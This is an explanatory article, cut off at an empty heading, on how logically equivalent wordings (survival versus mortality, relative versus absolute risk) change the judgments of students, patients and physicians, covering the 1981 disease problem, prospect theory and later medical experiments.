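# Equivalence framing effects on expert decision makers

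## What is an equivalence framing effect?

An equivalence framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by replacing one true description with a logically equivalent one. Suppose one surgeon tells patients that 90% of people survive an operation, and another tells them that 10% die. If the first surgeon's patients agree to the operation more often, and the two groups don't otherwise differ, the wording caused the difference. Psychologists have studied this experimentally since the early 1980s, mostly with students and members of the public. Whether professionals respond the same way matters more, because physicians, judges, fund managers and now the engineers who approve what an AI system does act on figures that someone else has chosen how to word.

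### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the experiment that most later studies copy. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group read about lives saved (the gain frame), and the other read about deaths (the loss frame).

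| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame, 152 students | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | one-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Loss frame, 155 students | 400 people die: 22% chose it | one-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die: 78% |

The sure options in the two rows are the same, since 200 survivors out of 600 leaves 400 dead. The gambles are also the same. On average, the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people and loses 2/3 × 600 = 400, which equals the outcome of the sure option. A person who dislikes gambling with lives can still reasonably prefer the sure option, but should then prefer it whether it is described as 200 people saved or 400 people dead. In net terms, half the sample instead moved from the sure option to the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths.

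These choices violate description invariance, the principle that a choice should depend on the outcomes and their probabilities, not on which equivalent description the chooser reads. Most decision theorists treat a violation as an error because the principle is such a weak requirement. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person should give each outcome a utility, weight it by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, sorted the theory's main assumptions by how easily a reasonable person could reject them. Many theorists had already dropped cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which the options turn out the same. Some had dropped transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Dominance, the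 rule that a chooser should take an option that is better in one circumstance and no worse in any other, looked essential, and nobody had rejected invariance. Theorists can therefore attribute risk aversion to taste, but they have no similar justification for a preference that reverses when only the wording changes.

Breaches can also cost money. In another of the 1981 problems, 150 people made two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the gamble on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman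 showed the combined amounts to a new group of 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

Not everyone accepts the charge of irrationality, and some critics argue that the two descriptions are not truly equivalent to a listener.

### Equivalent facts and different facts

Much of what is called framing is emphasis framing, in which each description brings up different considerations. For example, a politician can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. Both descriptions may be true, but each brings up considerations that the other leaves out, and logic doesn't require a voter to respond identically to different considerations. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, in which about 60% used emphasis frames and only about 20% used equivalent ones. General claims that "framing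 works" therefore often rest on studies that never tested description invariance.

A workable test of equivalence is whether a reader could derive either description from the other using only the information in the text. The disease problem passes because it states the total of 600 people. Statements about risk reduction often fail, and the failure is easy to miss.

Suppose a drug halves the risk of a stroke. That is a relative risk reduction of 50%: the fall in risk as a share of the starting risk. The absolute risk reduction is the same fall in percentage points, and the two are linked by simple arithmetic:

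absolute reduction = starting risk × relative reduction

For patients with a 2% starting risk of stroke, a 50% reduction brings the risk down to 1%. That is an absolute reduction of one percentage point, and a doctor would have to treat 100 of these patients to prevent one stroke. For patients who start at 40%, the same 50% reduction is 20 points, or one stroke prevented for every five patients treated. The two formats are equivalent for a reader who knows the starting risk, because that reader can convert one into the other. Someone who hears only "50%" can't work out the absolute reduction, which could be anything from near zero to 50 points. A physician who likes the drug better on hearing "50%" than on hearing "one point" may have guessed too high a starting risk. That might be a bad guess, and the report was a poor one, but the physician has not judged the same information inconsistently.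 Readers of any experiment that compares the two formats therefore need to check whether the participants also saw the starting risk.

### Why the preference flips

The best-known explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. Its first difference from expected utility theory is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than as final states of affairs. In the disease problem, the word "saved" invites readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "die" invites them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

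Value follows an S-shaped curve around the reference point. The curve is concave for gains, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. For example, the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. The curve is convex for losses, so each extra loss hurts less than the one before. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the curve. The value of a gain x is x^0.88, and the value of a loss of the same size is −2.25 × x^0.88. The figures are medians from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration. With the stated probabilities left as they are, the disease problem comes out like this:

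| | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8 | sure option |
| Loss frame | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −438.5 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 ≈ −417.7 | gamble |

Saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 is less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is less bad than losing 400 for certain. The preference reverses because of the curvature of the value function. Loss aversion doesn't explain the reversal, because its multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options in the loss frame and cancels out.

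Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. Under the 1992 estimates, a one-third chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.34, which barely changes the first row. A two-thirds chance of a loss has a weight of only about 0.56, which raises the value of the gamble in the second row to roughly −353 and makes the preference for gambling in the loss frame much stronger.

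Taken literally, this arithmetic predicts that everyone will take the sure option in the gain frame and gamble in the loss frame, but 28% gambled in the gain frame and 22% took the sure loss. Kühberger fairly objects that prospect theory has no error model, so it does not specify how many people should depart from the prediction, which makes it hard to test against rivals. One rival, fuzzy-trace theory, attributes the effect to a simple contrast between saving some people and perhaps saving none. Kühberger also describes a 2023 comparison of four formal models in which most people's choices fitted a hybrid. Prospect theory shows how a consistent way of valuing outcomes can produce inconsistent choices, but it is probably not the whole explanation.

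It cannot explain framing effects that involve no gamble. Ground beef labeled 80% lean is the same as ground beef labeled 20% fat, yet people rate it more highly under the first label. This is attribute framing, which describes a single property of a thing, while the disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing. (A widely used typology adds goal framing, which presents an act through the benefits of doing it or the costs of not doing it. Meta-analyses find that goal framing has very small effects.) Most researchers explain attribute framing by association, meaning that a favorable word brings favorable thoughts to mind. A favorable label makes a thing look better, whereas a gain frame in a risky choice makes people more cautious. Kühberger also cites recent work in which the attribute effect shrank or vanished once people could try the product, so firsthand experience may weaken the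 label's effect.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure of the effect is the framing gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of people who choose an option under each of the two descriptions. In the 1981 study, the gap for the sure option was 72 − 22 = 50 points.

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing the sure option in the two frames, whereas the gap compares the shares of people who chose it. The odds were 72 to 28, or 2.57, in the gain frame and 22 to 78, or 0.28, in the loss frame. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 9. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Equal gaps can have very different odds ratios. A move from 45% to 55% and a move from 1% to 11% are both ten-point gaps, but the first has an odds ratio of about 1.5 and the second about 12.

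Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. It suits ratings, such as how good the beef looks on a seven-point scale, and it lets a meta-analysis pool studies that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A similar measure for choices, Cohen's h, is calculated directly from two percentages.

The experiment's design matters as much as the choice of statistic. In a within-subjects experiment, each person sees both descriptions, so researchers can identify who switches, but participants may notice that the descriptions match and make their answers agree. A between-subjects experiment avoids this by showing each person only one description. It is also closer to ordinary life, where a report usually arrives in one wording, but it cannot show which individuals the wording affected. Kühberger describes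 about a quarter of the 1981 participants as not showing the effect, but nobody knows how they would have answered the other version. If the two groups were alike to begin with, though, the gap between their answers implies that at least 50% of these students would have switched from the sure option to the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths.

A framing effect can also occur without reversing the majority's choice. If 33% of people choose the sure option in the gain frame and 10% choose it in the loss frame, the wording had an effect, even though most people gambled in both frames.

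### How large it is in general samples

The 50-point gap found in 1981 was unusually large. Kühberger's review summarizes a 1999 meta-analysis he co-wrote, which covered more than 40 studies modeled on the disease problem. In those studies, 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. A 2022 project varied almost everything about the problem, from the stakes (lives, money, animals, crops) to the order of the options, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

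The newest large replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), also found a framing effect. It recruited 1,943 American adults and kept 1,697 after excluding duplicate, rushed or inconsistent responses, among others. The final sample matched the census on most traits, but it had too few people with less schooling. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Under the standard wording, 23.8% gambled in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame, a gap of 23.7 points and, from the raw counts, an odds ratio of about 2.9. Only 118 participants saw the standard wording, so these estimates are less precise than the full sample size suggests. A majority chose the sure option in both frames.

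Standardized effect sizes show much the same pattern, with some variation. A 1998 meta-analysis with about 30,000 participants estimated d at 0.31 across many kinds of framing task. Its 2018 successor estimated 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Such a correction normally lowers an estimate, and Kühberger himself calls the increase somewhat surprising. Studies that report every result, whatever the outcome, provide better evidence. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, from the Many Labs project, re-ran 13 psychological effects, including the disease problem, on 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Kühberger gives its framing result as d = 0.60. A survey covering 49 countries and more than 100,000 people found h = 0.61. An effect of 0.60 corresponds to a rise from 36% to 64%, or 28 percentage points.

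The evidence for other kinds of framing is weaker. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found an effect of d = 0.50 in between-subjects designs, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias. Kühberger knows of no overall estimate for attribute framing. The closest he found is a meta-analysis of food studies, in which favorable wording had a large effect on people's attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost none on their intentions (d = 0.05).

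A reasonable benchmark for experts is therefore a gap of 22 to 28 points on problems like the 1981 one. Surgeons with a 25-point gap would seem resistant compared with the original students, but they would be about as susceptible as everyone else. The benchmark holds best for moderate probabilities. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* presents evidence for an inverted-U pattern, in which the effect is smaller when the gamble involves extreme probabilities such as 1% or 99%. Many professional decisions involve similar probabilities, so a small gap among specialists could result from the probabilities in the question rather than from their training.

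## What did the 1982 lung cancer study show about physicians?

The best-known evidence that wording sways doctors comes from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982). Tversky, who had just published the disease problem with Kahneman, was one of the four authors. In the study, 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation.

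### The choice

Surgery kills some patients almost at once but leaves more of them alive after five years. Radiation kills nobody during treatment, but more of its patients die later. These were the figures for every 100 people treated:

| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
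| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

People in the survival (gain) frame read only the "alive" figures, such as "68 are alive at the end of the first year". People in the mortality (loss) frame read only the "dead" figures, such as "32 die by the end of the first year". Subtracting either set of figures from 100 gives the other, so the two versions are equivalent.

Neither treatment is obviously the right one. If deaths fall evenly within each period, the average patient lives for about 2.8 of the first five years after surgery and 2.9 after radiation. Surgery leaves 12 more people in every 100 alive at five years, but radiation avoids the risk of dying on the operating table. A patient could sensibly choose radiation to be surer of the next few months, or surgery for a better chance of seeing a child grow up. These trade-offs don't explain why the split between the two treatments should depend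 on whether people read about survivors or deaths.

McNeil and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the treatments' names, and had everyone make the choice from life-expectancy data as well. In all three populations, surgery was more attractive when the treatments were named, when the data gave life expectancy, and when the wording was about living. Only the last is an equivalence framing effect. The other two changed the information participants had, because the word "surgery" adds information that isn't in the figures, and an average life expectancy doesn't show when the deaths occur.

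### How large the effect was

Published accounts give two different sets of percentages. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that overall 75% chose surgery in the survival frame and 58% in the mortality frame, a gap of 17 points. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) reported that 18% of 247 people chose radiation in the survival frame and 44% of 336 people did in the mortality frame, which means 82% and 56% chose surgery, a gap of 26 points.

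The 17-point and 26-point gaps probably don't conflict. Tversky and Kahneman's figures cover 583 people, about half of the 1,153 participants, and the text they reproduced names both treatments and gives cumulative figures. The 17-point gap probably also averages in the versions that left the treatments unnamed or gave life expectancies, so 26 points is the better estimate for the wording people usually quote. General samples show gaps of 22 to 28 points on the disease problem, but the tasks differ enough that the match may be a coincidence.

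Popular accounts put the physicians' figures at 84% and 50%, a gap of 34 points. Tversky and Kahneman gave no separate percentages for physicians in 1986, so their account can't be used to check whether those figures are exact. They did state that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among clinic patients, which is consistent with a 34-point gap.

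It is safer to conclude that medical experience gave no visible protection against framing than that physicians are more susceptible than other people. The experiment had four versions, because the treatments were either named or unnamed and the wording was about either living or dying. If the physicians split evenly, about 106 read each version. With groups of that size, a gap of 34 points among physicians has a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, a range that includes the overall gap of 26 points.

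### Two mistakes in retelling it

The study's participants were physicians, students and patients, but many people know it from a shortened version in which they are all surgeons. In *Puzzle*, an online statistics exercise, one group of surgeons learns that 90% of patients survive the first month, and another learns that 10% die in that time. A large framing effect would be more alarming among surgeons, who know the operation firsthand, than among doctors who may never have treated lung cancer.

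The shortened version also leaves out most of the decision problem. Readers given only the 90% or the 10% figure can't see the benefit of surgery that might offset the early deaths. The experiment then looks like attribute framing, where one figure describes one thing, although participants weighed two treatments at three points in time.

The other mistake is to say that the physicians were prescribing, when they were choosing for themselves. LitCharts' guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman's popular book, describes them as more likely to recommend surgery after reading the survival figure. The mistake also appears in specialist work, where *Debiasing the framing effect in younger and older adults' medical decision making* (Woodhead, 2006) describes the choice as one made for a hypothetical lung cancer patient. A doctor advising someone else has a patient to examine, usually has colleagues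 to consult, and may be more or less willing to accept a risk of early death for a patient than for themselves. The 1982 result is therefore evidence of how physicians respond to figures, but it doesn't measure how often wording changes what they prescribe.

### Why survival wording favored the riskier treatment

The gain frame made people cautious in the disease problem, but in the lung cancer study it made them more willing to choose surgery, the treatment that might kill them within days. *The effects of framing on decision making* (Stoner, 2007) notes the same reversal in other studies of personal medical choices, and Macchi and Zulato call it the "reverse pattern".

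A difference in structure between the two problems explains much of the puzzle. The disease problem offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average. The lung cancer problem has no certain outcome, because both treatments are gambles on how long the patient will live. Surgery is riskier only in that its danger comes earlier, and radiation patients are more likely to die within five years.

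Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to how large radiation's early advantage looks in each framing. Cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% feels like a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. This follows from the value function of prospect theory, which is steepest near zero.

With the exponent of 0.88 from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, radiation's lead of ten lives at the end of treatment is worth 100^0.88 − 90^0.88 ≈ 5.1 when people count survivors and 10^0.88 ≈ 7.6 when they count deaths. Surgery's lead of 12 lives at five years is worth about 7.1 when they count survivors and 6.3 when they count deaths. Loss aversion cancels out, as it did in the disease problem. Surgery's later advantage therefore outweighs radiation's early one in the survival frame, but not in the mortality frame. The curve that makes people cautious about gains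 in the disease problem also makes them more willing to choose surgery in the survival frame. The sizes are again only illustrative, but the direction is right.

Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that the effect would vanish if people converted both versions into a single form, such as survival rates, before choosing. People evidently don't do this unprompted. But the conversion works only for readers who have understood the mortality figures, and some may not have.

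### Did people misread the deaths?

The mortality figures are cumulative. The 32 people dead by the end of the first year include the 10 who died during treatment, and the 66 dead by five years include all 32. Macchi and Zulato suspected that many readers add the numbers instead. That gives 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths after surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 after radiation, when the real totals are 66 and 78. Both sums are impossible for groups of 100 patients, and they make radiation seem to save more lives in the long run, when in fact surgery does.

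Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners expect each statement to be relevant and to tell them something new. Someone who has just read about 10 deaths therefore naturally takes the next number to mean additional deaths. The survival figures don't cause this confusion, because if 90 people live through treatment and 68 are alive a year later, the 68 must be among the 90.

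Macchi and Zulato tested the idea in three experiments in Italy. The first repeated the original problem with 150 students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, 50 each from medicine, statistics and other departments. In the survival frame, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality frame. This 61-point gap was more than twice the gap in the 1982 study.

Every group showed the effect. The correlation between frame and choice (0 means no link, 1 a perfect one) was 0.74 for statistics students, 0.60 for lay students and 0.52 for medical students. Because the effect was statistically significant in each group, Macchi and Zulato concluded that the groups did not differ. That doesn't quite follow, since three significant effects can still differ in size. With about 25 people per frame in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether medical training slightly reduced the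 effect, but it does rule out the idea that a medical or statistical education removes it.

The students' comments were more informative than their choices. Most students in the mortality frame said something was wrong with the math. One calculated totals of 108 and 101 and objected that there were only 100 people, but still chose radiation.

In the second experiment, 180 students read either the original text or a revised version. The revised mortality text counted each death only once. For surgery, it listed 10 deaths during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. For radiation, it listed 0, then 23, then 55 more. The revised survival text kept the original numbers but made clear that each group of survivors was part of the previous one, with 68 "of these" alive at one year.

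| | Surgery, survival frame | Surgery, mortality frame | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative figures | 64.4% | 22.2% | 42 points |
| Non-overlapping deaths | 73.3% | 71.1% | 2 points |

The fall from 42 points to 2 is too large to be explained by chance. All of it came from the mortality frame, where support for surgery more than tripled, as Macchi and Zulato's account predicts. Support also rose by about nine points in the survival frame, which by itself would have widened the gap. But each cell of the table holds only 45 people, so the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The data rule out a remaining effect as large as 26 points, but not one of 17.

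Separating the deaths by period keeps readers from wrongly adding cumulative figures, but it also changes which differences they see. In the cumulative version, radiation looks better at the end of treatment (0 deaths against 10) and at one year (23 against 32). In the new version, it looks better only at the end of treatment, while surgery has slightly fewer deaths in the first year after treatment (22 against 23) and far fewer after that (34 against 55). The survival text still showed radiation ahead at two of the three points. The new mortality text may therefore have made people more likely to choose surgery, hiding any effect the word "die" still had in favor of radiation. A cleaner test would separate the figures by period in both frames.

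The third experiment still suggests that misreading is the larger factor. Macchi and Zulato recruited 430 people online, with an average age of 29, and gave all of them mortality wording. Only 17.0% chose surgery when the figures were cumulative, compared with 68.5% with the "22 more" wording and 59.1% with interval figures, which state how many patients die between one point and the next. When asked whether the numbers were correct, 51.8% of the cumulative group said they were wrong, compared with about 11% in each of the other groups.

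The reasons people gave for their choices are the best evidence in the paper. In the cumulative group, 53 of the 117 people who chose radiation justified it by its long-term results, which are worse than surgery's, so they had almost certainly misunderstood the figures. Another 44 cited its short-term safety, which is a real advantage. If the 53 had chosen surgery instead, surgery's share in that group would have been 55%, close to the 59% in the interval group. On this rough count, misreading accounts for most of the difference between the formats. Macchi and Zulato caution that people may invent reasons after choosing, and that some may have added wrongly without noticing anything odd. Because nobody read survival wording, the experiment also can't show whether a framing effect remains once people understand the figures.

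### Earlier tests with interval figures

Other researchers had already tried interval figures in both frames and reached different conclusions. Woodhead ran her own experiment and also reviewed a 1987 study by Tengs and a 2004 study by Mashat, both with college students. *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008) found the effect in two of three versions of the problem, and Macchi and Zulato count the interval version as one of those two.

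| | Participants | Effect with cumulative figures | Effect with interval figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tengs | students | yes | no |
| Mashat | students | yes | no |
| Woodhead | younger adults | yes | yes |
| Woodhead | older adults | no | yes |
| Stoner | people over 60, deciding alone | no | no |
| Stoner | people over 60, deciding in pairs | yes | yes |
| Almashat and colleagues | students | yes | yes |

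If bad addition fully explained the effect, the last column would contain only "no". The results for Woodhead's older adults are especially hard to explain this way, since they showed the effect with the clearer figures and not with the confusing ones. But the studies were small, and a "yes" or "no" here means only that a result did or didn't pass a significance test. Woodhead divided 124 people into eight groups of about 15. Comparing two groups of that size gives a margin of error of around 35 points, so the test could easily miss an effect of the usual size, and a significant result is likely to overstate the effect. The table gives some reason to think that an effect can persist when the figures are clear, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of its size.

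### What this means for the physicians

Macchi and Zulato's experiments also found that people chose differently in the two frames, with larger gaps than in the original study. But they cast doubt on the usual explanation, that people understood the outcomes and weighed them differently. Many of the Italian participants seem instead to have made a reasonable choice based on the wrong death toll.

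A reader who adds the death figures and gets 108, but would accept the correction, still violates invariance as Tversky and Kahneman define it. They required the same choice whenever people would recognize on reflection that two descriptions match, even if they choose without reflecting. An editor can prevent this misreading by rewriting the ambiguous series of numbers, but clearer numbers won't help someone who understands them and is still more moved by 10 deaths than by 90 survivors.

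It is unknown how much of the 1982 gap came from misreading, but comparing the samples suggests that misreading contributed less than in Italy. In the survival frame, 82% of the 1982 participants chose surgery, as did 81% of the students in the first Italian experiment. In the mortality frame, 56% of the 1982 participants chose surgery, compared with between 17% and 22% in the three Italian experiments. If misreading drives people away from surgery, a smaller share of the 1982 participants probably misread the figures. The Italian translation may have made the figures sound more like separate groups of deaths than the English did.

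The physicians probably had an advantage here too, since doctors see cumulative survival figures in journals and in practice. Their result may therefore well be closer to a true framing effect than the students'. This is an inference from the physicians' training, and Macchi and Zulato's medical students can't confirm it, because they were about 23 on average and had little or no clinical experience. Testing it would require practicing physicians, interval figures in both frames, and a question asking how many patients are dead after five years.

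## How widely does wording change clinical decisions?

The lung cancer problem is a single decision, with an unusual trade-off between early and late deaths and figures that many people may misread. Researchers have since varied the wording of drug trials, screening risks and psychiatric cases for several thousand doctors. Equivalent descriptions often led these doctors to different judgments. The differences were usually smaller than in the 1982 study, but there are enough exceptions that nobody can safely predict the effect on a particular decision.

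### One drug trial, three wordings

The most useful comparison of doctors with patients comes from two mail surveys in Geneva. One went to every active clinician in the canton in 2007 and 2008, and just over 1,430 doctors judged the scenario. The other went to patients who had recently left the hospital, and 1,121 of them judged it. Both groups read about a trial in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but caused more digestive side effects. The researchers randomly varied the wording of the results and asked how the new drug compared with the old one.

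| Wording of the result | Doctors who rated the new drug better | Patients who rated the new drug better |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Mortality: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Relative: mortality reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |

(A further group read all three wordings together.)

The survival and mortality wordings are equivalent, and the framing gap between them was 16.5 points for doctors and 15.1 for patients.

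The new drug prevents two deaths per 100 patients in both versions, but two is about 2% of 94 survivors and a third of 6 deaths. Someone who judges the difference relative to those numbers will find the drug more impressive in the mortality version. Prospect theory's value function predicts the same effect. With the exponent of 0.88, the drug's advantage is worth 96^0.88 − 94^0.88 ≈ 1.0 when people count survivors and 6^0.88 − 4^0.88 ≈ 1.5 when they count deaths. Loss aversion would widen this gap. It canceled out in the lung cancer problem because each treatment's advantage was a number of deaths avoided, but here readers weigh deaths against digestive side effects.

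Describing outcomes as deaths made radiation more popular in the 1982 study and the new drug more popular in the Geneva study. In both cases, this wording favored the treatment with fewer deaths at the point where deaths were rare (0 against 10 at the end of treatment in 1982, and 4 against 6 in Geneva). The direction of the effect therefore depends on the numbers, and doctors don't always prefer a treatment described in positive terms. If a disease kills 95% of patients on the old drug and 93% on the new one, the death rates look almost the same, but the equivalent rise in survival from 5% to 7% looks substantial.

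The Geneva researchers had expected doctors to be less affected than patients, partly because a doctor who reads that 94% survived should be able to work out that 6% died. They found no significant difference in the effect between the two groups, and no sign that it varied with a doctor's age, sex, specialty or place of work. The two groups read slightly different texts. The doctors' version named the disease as HIV infection and stated that the result was statistically significant. Those details might have raised doctors' ratings of the drug under every wording, but there is no obvious reason they would widen the gap between wordings.

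Doctors and patients may match less closely than the percentages suggest. About 240 doctors and 280 patients read each version, so the doctors' gap has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. The doctors' true gap could be about 10 points smaller than the patients'. The surveys show that wording affects doctors, but they don't rule out that it affects them modestly less than patients.

### Relative risk

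The relative wording had by far the largest effect, but it is weaker evidence that doctors violate description invariance. Doctors who read only that mortality fell by a third were not told the starting risk, so those who were impressed may have been guessing at it.

The researchers gave some of the doctors a different relative figure, a 50% extension of survival, and about 90% of them rated the new drug better. The figure follows from the same trial if patients die at a constant rate. Average survival then equals one divided by the death rate, so cutting the rate by a third makes average survival 50% longer. A drug company could honestly advertise a third fewer deaths or 50% longer survival, while a skeptic could honestly describe the same result as two extra survivors per 100 patients.

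Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013), in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, told some physicians the starting risk, to separate the effect of the presentation format from the effect of not knowing that risk. The participants, 95 interns and residents at a public hospital in northeast Italy, read about an experimental drug for high blood pressure. They rated its effectiveness and their willingness to prescribe it on scales from −3 to 3.

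| Wording of the five-year result | Average effectiveness rating | Average willingness to prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: mortality fell from 7.8% to 6.3% | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Relative: mortality fell by 20.3% | 2.07 | 1.73 |
| Relative, with the starting risk of 7.8% | 2.24 | 2.06 |

Physicians who knew the starting risk could have worked out the absolute reduction, yet they rated the drug at least as highly as those who didn't know it. The fair comparison is between the absolute wording and the relative wording with a starting risk. On both scales the difference comes to a Cohen's d of about 1.1, well above the usual threshold for a large effect. (The versions don't match perfectly. A fall from 7.8% to 6.3% is a relative reduction of about 19%, not 20.3%, but one percentage point is too little to explain the result.)

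With only about 30 physicians per version, the experiment can't give a precise estimate, but missing information is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Knowing the starting risk appears to lower effectiveness ratings by at most about 0.2 points, if at all, while the gap between the absolute wording and the bare relative wording was 0.85. Marcatto and colleagues think the large number itself impresses physicians. They couldn't tell whether the physicians thought the starting risk was irrelevant or didn't know how to combine it with the relative figure.

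Doctors also often see relative figures. *Characteristics and reporting of number needed to treat*, a note from the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service, summarizes a review of 875 controlled trials that six major journals published in selected years between 2001 and 2019. Only 28.5% of the trials reported an absolute risk reduction, and 8.7% reported how many patients a doctor would need to treat to prevent one bad outcome. Marcatto and colleagues cite a 2000 survey in which 83% of news media reports on the benefits of medicines gave risk reductions only in relative terms.

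Newer work suggests that doctors lack an intuitive sense of effect sizes in any format. Giese, Gaissmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency in Risk Communication of Trials with Time-to-event Outcomes in Medicine*, tested 250 German general practitioners on results from trials that record when an event such as death occurs. Each doctor saw results in four formats: a hazard ratio (which compares how fast events occur in the two groups), the delay before the event, the average survival time within a fixed period, and the absolute risk reduction. The true effect size varied between doctors.

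As a group, the doctors failed to rank the larger effects above the smaller ones. They judged a treatment with the same effect to be less effective, but more acceptable, when the effect was given as an average survival time. The four formats aren't strictly equivalent, because converting one into another usually requires the full survival curves, so the experiment doesn't test description invariance. It does suggest that wording can have so much influence because a doctor who doesn't know whether a four-month gain is large has little else to base a judgment on. *Communicating Time-to-Event Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials*, which *Medical Decision Making* published online in May 2026, is probably the published version of this experiment.

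### Screening, surgery and psychiatric admission

Rating a drug is some way from deciding what to do with a patient. Blumenthal-Barby, Bui and Krieger (2014), in *Framing Effects on Physicians’ Judgment and Decision Making*, came closer by asking American internists for recommendations in five hypothetical cases. Three of the cases varied the description of a risk or benefit:

| Recommendation | First wording | Second wording | Framing gap |
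|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the Pap test within one to two years | Cancer risk as a frequency: 79.3% | Cancer risk as a percentage: 62.5% | 17 points |
| Prefer raloxifene to tamoxifen for preventing cancer | Outcomes as gains: 41.7% | Outcomes as losses: 26.6% | 15 points |
| Remove the other breast as a precaution | Mortality: 63.7% | Survival: 45.8% | 18 points |

The mastectomy result needs care because the abstract describes the wording in two ways. Its account of the method contrasts an increase in survival with a decrease in mortality, but its results contrast an increase in mortality with a decrease in survival. The first pair describes the benefit of operating and the second seems to describe the harm of not operating, so they are different questions. On either reading, physicians who saw mortality figures were more likely to recommend surgery, as one would expect from the Geneva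 result if the death rates were low.

The other two cases changed the facts by adding the cost of a test or changing the patient's sex. Neither change had a significant effect.

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues invited 5,000 internists, and 159 (3%) completed the survey. The comparison between wordings is still valid at that response rate if the wordings were randomly assigned. But internists who volunteer for a survey about decision making may differ from those who don't, and with about 80 people per version, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. The three gaps are close to the one in Geneva, but they are too imprecise for this agreement to be strong evidence.

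The choice between frequencies and percentages also affected psychiatrists' decisions. In an experiment funded by an English mental health trust, 678 psychiatrists read about a patient who might need a hospital bed and decided whether to admit them. More chose to admit when the patient's risk was given as a frequency (in the style of "20 out of 100") than when the same risk was given as a percentage. If the groups were of similar size, the test statistic implies a gap of at most about 10 percentage points. Frequencies also made the internists more cautious, perhaps because a frequency prompts readers to picture the people who come to harm.

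More of the psychiatrists also chose admission when the text called the risk "high" than when it called the same risk "low". Those labels aren't equivalent descriptions, because calling a 20% risk high adds an opinion about how much it matters. A psychiatrist may reasonably give a colleague's opinion some weight.

A change of format can also alter decisions by helping doctors understand the facts. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) gave doctors information about a diagnostic test as plain text, a nomogram (a chart for reading off probabilities), a plot or a tree of frequencies. Of those who read the text, 11.8% reported the correct probability of disease after the test, compared with 25.8% for the nomogram, 35.3% for the tree and 39.9% for the plot. Doctors who saw the plot were also more likely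 to treat the patient than those who read the text (odds ratio 1.49). The tree had a similar odds ratio (1.43), but it narrowly missed statistical significance. At least some of these doctors probably decided differently because they understood the risk better, so a difference between two formats doesn't by itself show that either one misled doctors.

### When wording makes no difference

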